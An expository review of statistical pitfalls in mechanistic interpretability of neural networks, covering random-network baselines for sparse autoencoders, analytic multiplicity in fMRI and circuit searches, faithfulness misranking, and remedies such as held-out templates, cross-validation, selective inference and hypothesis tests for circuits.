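In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The noise control had all the learned weights, but its activations had no consistent relation to the text. Each token still had its own fixed vector in the fully randomized version, which had learned nothing. So a high score seems to depend mainly on a consistent relation between text and activations, which a network has before any training. The control's low score also suggests that the scorer wasn't relying on a cue in the layout of the examples, like the ninth token always being marked in the Neuronpedia tests.

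Trained and randomized networks did not always score similarly. Randomized versions of the smallest Pythia model scored noticeably lower than the trained version, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found that the scores separated trained networks from random ones well.

The kind of randomness also affected the results. On several measures, networks with matched random weights resembled the trained model more than the initial version did, especially in the larger models. Training changes the overall size of the weights, so a trained network could score better than its initial version partly because of that change.

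Heap and colleagues did find that features in the trained and randomized models differed in how specific they were. They measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was usually lower and did not show this rise, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

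To count as abstract, a feature has to respond to varied tokens and have an explanation that predicts when it fires. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the noise control had it too. An average fuzzing score doesn't separate abstract features from trivial ones, since a trivial feature can score well with an explanation like "fires on the word *the*."

Part of the reason why random networks give such tidy features may be simple algebra. Suppose that each input vector x is a sum of a few active directions from a large dictionary D, plus some noise:

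x = Dz + ε

Here z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same few coefficients are active, and only the dictionary has changed, from D to WD. We can use an SAE to look for this structure in the output as well as the input. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but the team's small simulations suggest that random networks can preserve such structure and may even make activations look sparser than the input. The team did not determine whether the preserved structure or the added sparsity matters more in a transformer.

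### Randomizing the tool instead of the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. The team made three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
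- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when features fire are random and never change, while the directions and firing thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per dictionary. The paper's main comparison is between fully trained SAEs and the best of these baselines:

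| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: accuracy in predicting from a description whether a text activates the feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: accuracy in detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: changing one fact about a subject while leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close matches come largely from the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough for almost any direction to reach a cosine of 0.6 with whatever direction is most useful, whereas two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal, and the SAE's encoder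 is trained without this constraint.

The stricter baselines, which froze either the decoder or the encoder, did worse. They reconstructed only about 0.6 of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for interpretability, because the score depends on when a feature fires, which only the encoder controls. Training the SAE clearly helped on these measures, but less than one would expect if high scores required training.

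Sparse probing is the exception. The frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at one setting, with both scoring 0.70, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50. The team attributes this to the size of the dictionary, since some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with any concept by chance. Unlike a false positive from a small sample, a random direction can have a real correlation with sentiment or programming language that would hold up on any number of new texts. The direction was in the dictionary by chance, but because its correlation is real, neither held-out data nor a multiple-testing correction would remove it.

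The same paper also ran the opposite check, using data whose true features were known. The team generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 invented features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

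The SAEs mainly found the most common features. Given the range of frequencies in the simulation, the most frequent 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from a small part of the dictionary.

When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Another type of SAE, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features while still reconstructing about 67% of the variance. The simulated features were independent, unlike those in a real network, so these percentages may not apply to real networks. Even so, the results show that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

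### A p-value from random copies

Neither of these studies gives a rule for deciding whether a particular finding beats the random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, listed by ICML in 2026) proposes using the p-value from the test of BERT's sentiment probes. This p-value works for any score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

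The added 1 counts the trained network. If it were another random network, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1).

The paper's appendix tries this on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each:

| Task | Network and data | What was random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, 1,000 sentences | The whole network | No layer beat the random networks |
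| Parts of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | The whole network | Only the middle layers did |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M, place names | Everything except the embeddings | The final layers did |

With 20 random networks, p can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. A layer therefore passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all 20.

The part-of-speech result is not significant after correcting for the 12 BERT layers tested. Bonferroni's correction would require p ≤ 0.0042, which no layer can reach with fewer than 239 random networks. Benjamini–Hochberg would give a significant result only if all 12 layers had beaten all 20 random networks, and they did not. The peak in the middle layers agrees with earlier work and may well still be real. More random networks would help test this, as would a single test comparing the trained network's best layer with each random network's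 best layer.

The size of the gap, as well as the ranking, supports the geography result. By the final layers, the trained network's score was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' mean. Whatever the distribution, the probability of a value at least that far above the mean is at most 0.0016. If 20 networks are enough to estimate the standard deviation reasonably well, the result would remain significant after correcting for the model's 12 layers.

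The paper leaves unclear whether random layers made places easier or harder to locate in that experiment. The score is R², the share of the variation in location that the probe accounts for. The paper reports about 0.12 for the embeddings alone, then says that passing them through random layers "decreases" it to about 0.38. At least one of these numbers, or the word, must be wrong. The numbers may have been swapped, or 0.38 may have lost a minus sign, since R² on held-out data can be negative. The comparison between learned and random layers doesn't depend on how this is resolved.

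The paper also goes too far in saying that no dead-salmon artefact can remain with fully randomized weights. A random network would still pass the test about one time in 21 at any given layer, and more often at one or more of 12 layers. The paper calls the test a very low bar, mainly because many different explanations can fit the same network.

### What a random network can rule out

In the resting scans, every area reported as active was a false positive, because there was no task. A finding in a random network can be real, since the network passes on information about its input. It is false only if the researcher claims that the network learned it.

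The right comparison therefore depends on the claim:

| Comparison | What it removes | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | The activations contain information about the label |
| Fully random weights | Everything the network learned | Training improved the score |
| Random layers, learned embeddings | What the later layers learned | The later layers added something to the word vectors |
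| New random vector for each token | The consistent link between text and activations | The activations reflect the text |
| Partly frozen SAE | Part of what the SAE learned | Training the SAE improved the score |

BERT's sentiment probes show how much the choice matters. They would almost certainly beat shuffled labels, yet they didn't beat random weights.

The geography experiment compared the trained model with a control that had random layers but kept the learned embeddings. The embeddings alone predicted location far better than guessing, since words that occur together in text often name places near each other. If the control had used fully random weights, the trained model's final layers could have outperformed it just by passing this information on. Because the control had the same embeddings, the final layers could outperform it only if the trained layers contributed something beyond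 the embeddings.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random. This would be a poor null for most linear probes, because a probe with its weights rotated to match does equally well. It would be more useful for testing a claim about single units, since a rotation mixes every unit with all the others. If the rotated coordinates contain equally good "grammar units", the original units are no better at picking out grammar than coordinates along random directions.

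A trained network that scores no better than a random one may still have learned the feature, because the two can reach the same score in different ways, as the entropy results show. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both say that their results count against the usual scores and do not show that SAEs fail. A better score than a random network's doesn't show that the trained network uses the information, and the advantage may come simply from the scale of the weights.

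Random networks are hardest to beat as a baseline when single words or symbols in the input already mark the feature. Heap and colleagues contrast language with chess, where earlier work found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. A rare word is a sparse event in the text and usually has a meaning of its own, so even a random network will have something like a feature for it. A knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, and no single symbol in the game record marks it. The random baseline is therefore most important for features that someone could detect with a list of words, such as Ma and colleagues' "reasoning" features.

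None of these three network studies measured how often a complete analysis reports a finding when there is none, as Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson did. For the sarcasm search, that would mean repeating the whole search on many random networks and counting how many yield a "sarcasm feature" the researcher would have been willing to publish. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one processor, so a thousand would take 500 processor-days. A search over units or attention heads needs no SAE, so on a small model, testing a thousand random copies would take little more time than running the prompts.

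## Different defensible analyses, different findings

A researcher who analyses brain scans has to decide how much to smooth the images, whose data to exclude for head movement, which threshold to use and much else. Most of these decisions have several reasonable answers. If she tries ten versions of the analysis and reports the one she likes best, her readers see only one of the ten tests she ran.

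Suppose there is no effect, and the z-scores from any two versions have a correlation of 0.8 because they come from the same data. The chance that at least one of the ten passes a two-sided threshold of 0.05 is then about 17%. That is well below the 40% for ten independent tests, but more than three times the rate she reports. Bonferroni's correction would deal with this if she knew how many versions to count, but often she can't know. Even a single analysis can have this problem if she chose the settings after looking at the data and would have chosen others had the data looked different.

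### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much such choices matter in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. They gave 70 research teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept simulated gambles. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether losses changed activity in a particular part of the prefrontal cortex. Hadhazy reports in *Complex data workflows contribute to reproducibility crisis in science, Stanford scientists say* that the teams used different statistical models, software and thresholds, and disagreed on the boundaries of the brain regions.

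Schrage (2020) reports in *Gray matter?* that no two teams followed the same procedure. At least 84% of them agreed on four of the hypotheses, but only 63% to 79% agreed on each of the other five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority.

*The Failure of Blobology* (Hanson, 2022) lists the share of teams that answered yes to each hypothesis, which ranges from 5.7% (4 teams) on three hypotheses to 84.3% (59 teams) on one. (It gives 22.4% for the second hypothesis, which isn't a whole number of teams. Fifteen teams, or 21.4%, would fit Schrage's figures.) Based on these counts, two random teams would disagree on a given hypothesis about 30% of the time. Every hypothesis had at least four teams on each side, so a researcher who chose among the 70 analyses after seeing the results could have supported either answer to any of the nine questions.

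The teams' answers differed more than the statistical maps behind them. Each team also submitted its map without a threshold, and a large group of these maps correlated strongly with one another. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with nine teams' maps for the first hypothesis. When the maps were cut off at a t-value of 3, some showed large clusters and others almost nothing, but without the cut-off most showed a similar pattern at different strengths. Taylor and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent disagreement came from applying thresholds before comparing the maps.

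A threshold can exaggerate small differences within a single analysis too. Taylor and colleagues repeated a group analysis of 47 people, leaving out one person at a time. Leaving out one person cut the number of significant clusters by 25%, and leaving out another raised it by 18%.

Most of the maps did correlate, but this is only a partial defense of the teams' conclusions. A correlation ignores overall strength, so two maps can correlate perfectly even if every t-value in one is twice as large as in the other. Whether a team can say that an effect exists depends on that strength. A minority of the maps also had a different pattern altogether.

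Other imaging methods have the same problem to some degree. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compares 38 analyses of data from fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. At least 80% of the research groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the participants as a whole.

### Combining analyses of the same data

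In a **multiverse analysis**, the researcher runs many reasonable versions of an analysis and reports all the results. This shows how much the finding depends on the choice of version, but not which version is correct, since the researcher assumes they are all reasonable.

Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, worked out how to combine the versions into a single map. The usual way to pool K independent studies, Stouffer's method, adds up their z-scores and divides by √K. But K analyses of the same scans are not independent. If Q is the matrix of correlations between them and **1** is a column of ones, the average of their z-scores has a variance of

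**1**ᵀQ**1** / K².

When every pair has the same correlation ρ, this equals (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. For 20 analyses with a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.81, while Stouffer's method assumes 0.05. The standard deviation of the combined z-scores is therefore about four times what it should be, and a two-sided test at 0.05 would give a false positive about 63% of the time.

The team's correction divides the average z-score by the square root of its actual variance. If the 20 analyses had an average z-score of 1.5, Stouffer's method would give 6.7, which looks like very strong evidence. The corrected value is 1.67, which isn't significant in a two-sided test. In simulations without any effect, the corrected method kept false positives at 5%.

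The team then combined 55 of the 70 teams' maps for the first hypothesis. With the corrected average, 9% of voxels passed an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. They also tried generalized least squares, which gives less weight to analyses that closely resemble others and is in theory more precise. With this method, 48% of voxels passed, and most of those voxels came from a group of teams whose maps ran in the opposite direction to the majority's. The two methods gave similar results on 24 analyses from one laboratory, which were more uniform, with 28% to 32% of voxels passing.

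Lefort-Besnard and colleagues recommend the corrected average as the default. The researcher still has to choose how to combine the analyses, and no way of combining them removes a mistake they all share.

### Seven choices in a circuit search

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied a multiverse analysis to circuits to test whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same explanation of the same model. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

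Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations:

- the objective for scoring edges (7 options)
- what replaces an ablated activation (7)
- how to corrupt the prompts (4)
- the metric for judging the circuit (4)
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size (3)
- the wording of the prompts (2)
- the random sample of prompts (5)

Two of the replacement methods don't use corrupted prompts, so the plan came to 18,480 analyses. Every analysis using one of the scoring objectives crashed, which left 15,840. In more than half of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers.

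Two analyses picked at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was a large circuit mostly in the early layers. The next most common, made in 28.5%, was a small circuit mostly in the late layers.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size:

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
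| Size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Size left out of the claim, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, compared in the same way | 38.2% |

The 27.1% is an average over very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always led to the same claim, while those with 10 edges led to different claims about 45% of the time. Most of the analyses were near one of these extremes, so 27% doesn't describe a typical small circuit or a typical large one. Random circuits of 10 edges led to different claims more often, 73% of the time, so the searches did find something about the network. But the study covers one model and one task, and over half of the circuits that survived came from a single metric.

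### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason to be less worried. The copying circuits they found had different edges but worked on one another's prompts, so different claims about edges could describe one mechanism. They also repeated each search three times under the same conditions, and the repeats gave different circuits too, again with no sign that the circuits computed anything different.

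Similar analyses can find different circuits when two routes carry the same signal. A search that removes edges one at a time may drop the first route because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. A small change in the prompts can reverse the order, so the search keeps the first route instead.

To check that the test didn't find every pair of circuits interchangeable, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer after another. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the team's method found circuits that differed in function as well as in their edges.

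Mahale disputes that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are interchangeable in this way. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two circuits are right or wrong on the same prompts, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015.

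This is weaker evidence than it seems. The smallest circuits chose the correct name about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, so they had little ability to share. The most accurate circuits were correct about 95% of the time. Two such circuits would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so kappa depends on a few errors. They could use the same mechanism and still fail on different prompts because each lacks different edges. Swapping activations between conditions, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, tests more directly whether the mechanism is shared.

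The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed how common the tokens were, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method. Some differences between circuits are real, because Rai and colleagues found that circuits failed on other variants of the same task.

### Choosing the better of two circuits

When a search finds several circuits, researchers usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this picks the better circuit. They compared pairs of circuits with equal numbers of components or edges. For most tasks, they defined the better circuit as the one that more often gave the full network's answer on new prompts. They counted a pair as misranked if the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness.

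Measuring a circuit's faithfulness requires replacing the signals outside the circuit. For circuits found with one gradient-based method on four language-model tasks, faithfulness misranked 24.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts. For the same circuits, it misranked 46.2% when the replacements were averages over many prompts, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

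These errors were small. In misranked pairs, the worse circuit matched the network's answer on 1.10 percentage points fewer prompts in the first case and 1.54 in the second. With 100 test prompts, a score of 98% has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, so some of these pairs may have been in the wrong order by chance. The comparison also favours replacements from other prompts, because the team used that method to decide which circuit was better. If they had used averages to decide this instead, the averages would probably have done better.

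Other results are harder to dismiss. The team made circuits for comparing years by swapping parts of a published circuit for other parts of the network. Measuring faithfulness with zeros as the replacement values misranked 53.4% of pairs of circuits, and the worse circuit trailed the better one by an average of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues think the replacements themselves cause the trouble, because the circuit has to work with inputs it would never normally receive. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the network's original signals. In 96 of them, this reversed the ranking both on the prompts used to find the fix and on new ones. The check on new prompts was important because each pair got up to 50 attempts. Of 72 fixes that restored only about 5% of the connection groups, 12 failed that check.

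### When several explanations fit perfectly

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask the more basic question of whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability would single out one explanation even if researchers could measure everything.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always predict different data:

θ ≠ θ′ ⟹ P_θ ≠ P_θ′

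The model y = (a + b)x isn't identifiable. If the data fit y = 5x, then a + b is 5, but no amount of data will show whether a is 2 or 4.

The team looked for the same problem in networks small enough that it could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute XOR. One works out "A or B" and "A and B", then returns 1 if only the first is true. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then returns 1 if either is true.

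These algorithms give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network should help tell them apart. A researcher can replace an internal value with its value on another input and check whether the output changes as it would under a given algorithm. The team tested two candidate algorithms on the XOR network this way, and each passed perfectly in several places. Many different circuits also computed XOR without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

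XOR has only four possible inputs, so there was no sampling noise and no more data to collect. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the competing explanations all had perfect scores. A comparison with random networks would not have helped either if several explanations beat that baseline.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the main cause of the field's unreliable findings. It describes two forms. In underspecification, several explanations fit the same observations. In overdetermination, a network has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, so even experiments that change the network can support more than one explanation. The paper argues that method settings then determine which explanation a researcher finds, and that false discoveries become more likely as the number of possible explanations grows.

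That seems too broad. In the search for a sarcasm feature, chance effects shrink as the researcher adds prompts, and a correction limits the false positives. The paper also acknowledges that identifiability is only an analogy here, because researchers have not yet set up interpretability as a formal statistical problem.

Researchers may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or lets people control it. Two explanations can also coexist if they answer different questions or work at different levels of detail. The team ruled out this second possibility in their experiments by fixing the question and the standards in advance.

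### Noise, method or redundancy

Disagreement caused by noise should shrink as researchers add prompts, as long as the new prompts are varied enough. Some of the disagreement in larger networks is clearly noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in examples with the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. In Mahale's study, though, using the same sample of prompts barely lowered the disagreement, from 73.2% to 73.1%. The choice of method had a much larger effect, with the combination of replacement and corruption methods accounting for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale).

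Using more prompts doesn't resolve a disagreement between methods, though asking a more precise question sometimes can. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. Both results are correct. The model needs the signal from these neurons, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about the particular city.

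The metrics in Mahale's study may disagree for a similar reason. Sufficiency usually measures how well a circuit performs alone, and comprehensiveness measures how much the network's performance drops without it. A small circuit can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness if the network has another way to do the task.

Real redundancy would remain even with unlimited prompts and an agreed method. Yavuz looked for it in three other small models, using questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" could make a model prefer Simba to Scar. This worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, and never with random neurons. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group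 of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

This may overstate how much redundancy there is, because the neurons' effects came fairly close to adding up. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 4 units and the 12 neurons together can shift that by 10. A researcher may be able to split them into two sets worth 5 units each, and either set will change the answer even though neither is a backup for the other. This would also explain why Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference was below 4 units, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. (Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.)

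Either way, the two subsets don't contradict each other. Each can change the answer, and a researcher would be wrong only to call one of them the only mechanism. The conflict in the XOR network is harder to resolve, because two different algorithms fit the network perfectly on every possible input. No one knows whether the same is true of language models, which are far too large for anyone to check every candidate explanation.

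## How to keep selection from distorting the test

When researchers pick heads, features or circuits because they scored well, the scores are too high. Better statistics can help with this problem, though not with the less common one of choosing between two explanations that both fit a network perfectly. The 2009 policy for circular analysis already listed the main remedies for brain imaging, but some are easier to apply to neural networks and others are harder. Splitting the data is easy because researchers can readily get more prompts. Committing to an analysis in advance is harder because the network is always available for more experiments.

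### Splitting by template

The simplest remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Prompts from the same template share its quirks, so the researcher should hold out whole templates instead of individual prompts. If her text comes from a corpus, she should hold out whole topics or sources, so that sentences from one article never end up in both sets.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) varied the vocabulary and the template separately. It tested a circuit for subject-verb agreement on 13 new subjects, on 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs, and across templates. The circuit passed most of these tests but failed when an adverb came just before the verb. Also, activations from the other templates worked well in one template, but that template's activations did not work well in the others. Testing only the first direction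 would have missed this failure.

Testing on a new format can also show that a circuit's description is wrong. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which names the person who receives an object, on prompts where the algorithm attributed to it should fail completely. The circuit did far better than the full network, so it was not a faithful copy of the network on these prompts, and the algorithm did not explain its success.

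Splitting makes the test somewhat less precise. If a researcher has 20 templates and holds out ten, the standard error of her test will be about 40% larger than if she could use all 20. If the templates differ a lot, she can make up the loss only by writing more of them.

Splitting the data can't test a result on templates that nobody thought of. Wu and colleagues point out that the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited, so it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task. A held-out set also stops being independent if the researcher looks at the result, changes her selection and tests again on the same prompts, because those prompts have then influenced the selection.

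### Selecting again in every fold

Cross-validation uses every prompt for both selection and testing, but never in the same round. A researcher could split 20 templates into five folds of four, then in each round select heads using 16 templates and measure them on the other four.

As with the voxels in the decoding example, she has to repeat the selection in every round. Suppose that in the sarcasm search, with 16,384 features and 50 prompts of each kind, none of the features is related to sarcasm. She picks the 100 features that are most active on the sarcastic prompts compared with the sincere ones. If the features are independent and roughly normal, each of these will differ between the groups by about 0.57 standard deviations by chance. When she adds the 100 features together, the noise partly cancels, and the groups' totals differ by about 5.7 standard deviations. A simple cutoff on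 this total will sort more than 99% of the prompts correctly.

Cross-validating only the cutoff would still give more than 99% accuracy, because she already used the prompts in each held-out fold to choose the features. If she instead chooses the features again in each round, using only the training prompts, accuracy falls to about 50%.

This method requires running the search five times, and each run may pick different heads. The average therefore measures how well the search procedure works, not how much any particular set of ten heads matters. The rounds also share most of their training prompts, so their results are not independent, and a standard error that treats them as independent is usually too small.

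The researcher can get a single set by keeping the heads that most rounds picked. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does something similar with individual prompts. It finds a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. It sets aside another 200 prompts for evaluation, which is necessary because the choice of components depended on all 1,000.

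### Correcting the p-value for the selection

When researchers can't split the data, they can use **selective inference** to correct the p-value instead. It measures how surprising a result is among the cases in which they would have made the same selection.

Suppose a researcher reports a unit's score only if it is above 2, and the score of a unit with no effect follows a standard normal distribution. She finds a unit with a score of 2.5. The usual one-sided p-value is 0.006. But she would never have reported a score below 2, so the fair comparison is with chance scores above 2:

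P(Z > 2.5 | Z > 2) = 0.0062 / 0.0228 = 0.27.

These scores follow a truncated normal distribution, under which the unit would need a score of about 3.05 to reach p = 0.05.

The same idea works for the best of 144 attention heads. The top head was selected because it scored higher than the runner-up, so if the scores are independent, the runner-up's score is the cutoff. If the top head scores 4.5 and the runner-up 2.5, the selective p-value is about 0.0005. If the runner-up had scored 4.4, the p-value would be 0.63, even though the evidence about the top head is the same. Bonferroni's correction gives about 0.0005 in both cases, so selective inference adds little when the candidates are few enough to count.

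Selective inference is more useful when neither Bonferroni correction nor data splitting is practical. Some image networks come with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) note in *si4onnx* that an image of only 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, far too many for Bonferroni correction. The data can't be split either, because there is only one image.

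Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied selective inference to this problem. Their test of a brain scan works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks a salient region in the scan.
2. The test statistic is the difference in average brightness between this region and the same region in a healthy person's scan.
3. The software changes this difference while holding everything else about the two images fixed, and finds all the values for which the network would still mark exactly the same region.
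4. It compares the observed difference with a normal distribution restricted to those values.

In tests on 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels, the selective test kept false positives at about 5% with a threshold of 0.05, while an ordinary test that ignored the selection did not. The Bonferroni correction also kept false positives within the limit but detected the fewest real signals. In one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002.

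Step 3 is the main obstacle for larger networks. Miwa and colleagues could carry it out exactly because their networks consist of piecewise linear operations, so the software only has to find the points where one linear piece ends and the next begins. The number of pieces grows with the size of the network. In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) say the approach doesn't fit transformers for graph data, because some of their operations are not close to piecewise linear.

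*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) may partly overcome that obstacle. It replaces the exact calculation with a search over a fine grid of values, running the network at each one. For a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective p-value was 0.801.

Language models have a further problem. All these methods assume that the input is a signal plus normally distributed noise, and text has no such noise. A token can't be slightly brighter. The tests also answer a different question from the one interpretability researchers usually ask. Nishino and colleagues' guarantee holds even for a badly trained network, because the null hypothesis is about the input. A small p-value shows that the marked region really differs from the rest, but it doesn't show that the network used the difference. (Knockoffs also avoid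 splitting the data, but they need a good model of how the features vary together.)

### Testing a whole circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests: that a circuit does the task as well as the full network, that the rest of the network can't do the task, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. They added two easier tests that compare the circuit with random ones.

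| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the circuit must |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40% to 60% of prompts | Keep the null |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time | Keep the null for every edge |
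| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Reject the null |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Reject the null |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, so the team added random paths to the circuit and assumed that these did nothing useful. The team also applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

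The team tested six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that a compiler built to follow a known program, and these passed the first three tests. The equivalence test did not really apply to them, because they gave exactly the same output as the full network. The other four came from trained networks, and none passed the equivalence test. They outscored the full network on only 3% to 24% of prompts.

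Only the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed the independence test, and it also passed the minimality test. The paper is inconsistent about a circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation. In the main text, the circuit passes the minimality test, but according to an appendix, fewer than half its edges were significant. The two GPT-2 circuits, one for naming a recipient and one for comparing years, failed all three tests. The team could remove about 20% of the edges from the recipient circuit and 50% from the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

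All four circuits did much better against random circuits. With 100 random circuits, a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass the sufficiency test. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when each random circuit contained 90% of the model's edges. All four also passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from the rest of the network.

When ablation used replacement values from corrupted prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

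A circuit passes each of the first three tests if the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so using too few prompts makes it easier to pass. The team acknowledges that it did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so it would fail a circuit that was slightly worse on every prompt but pass one that was far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

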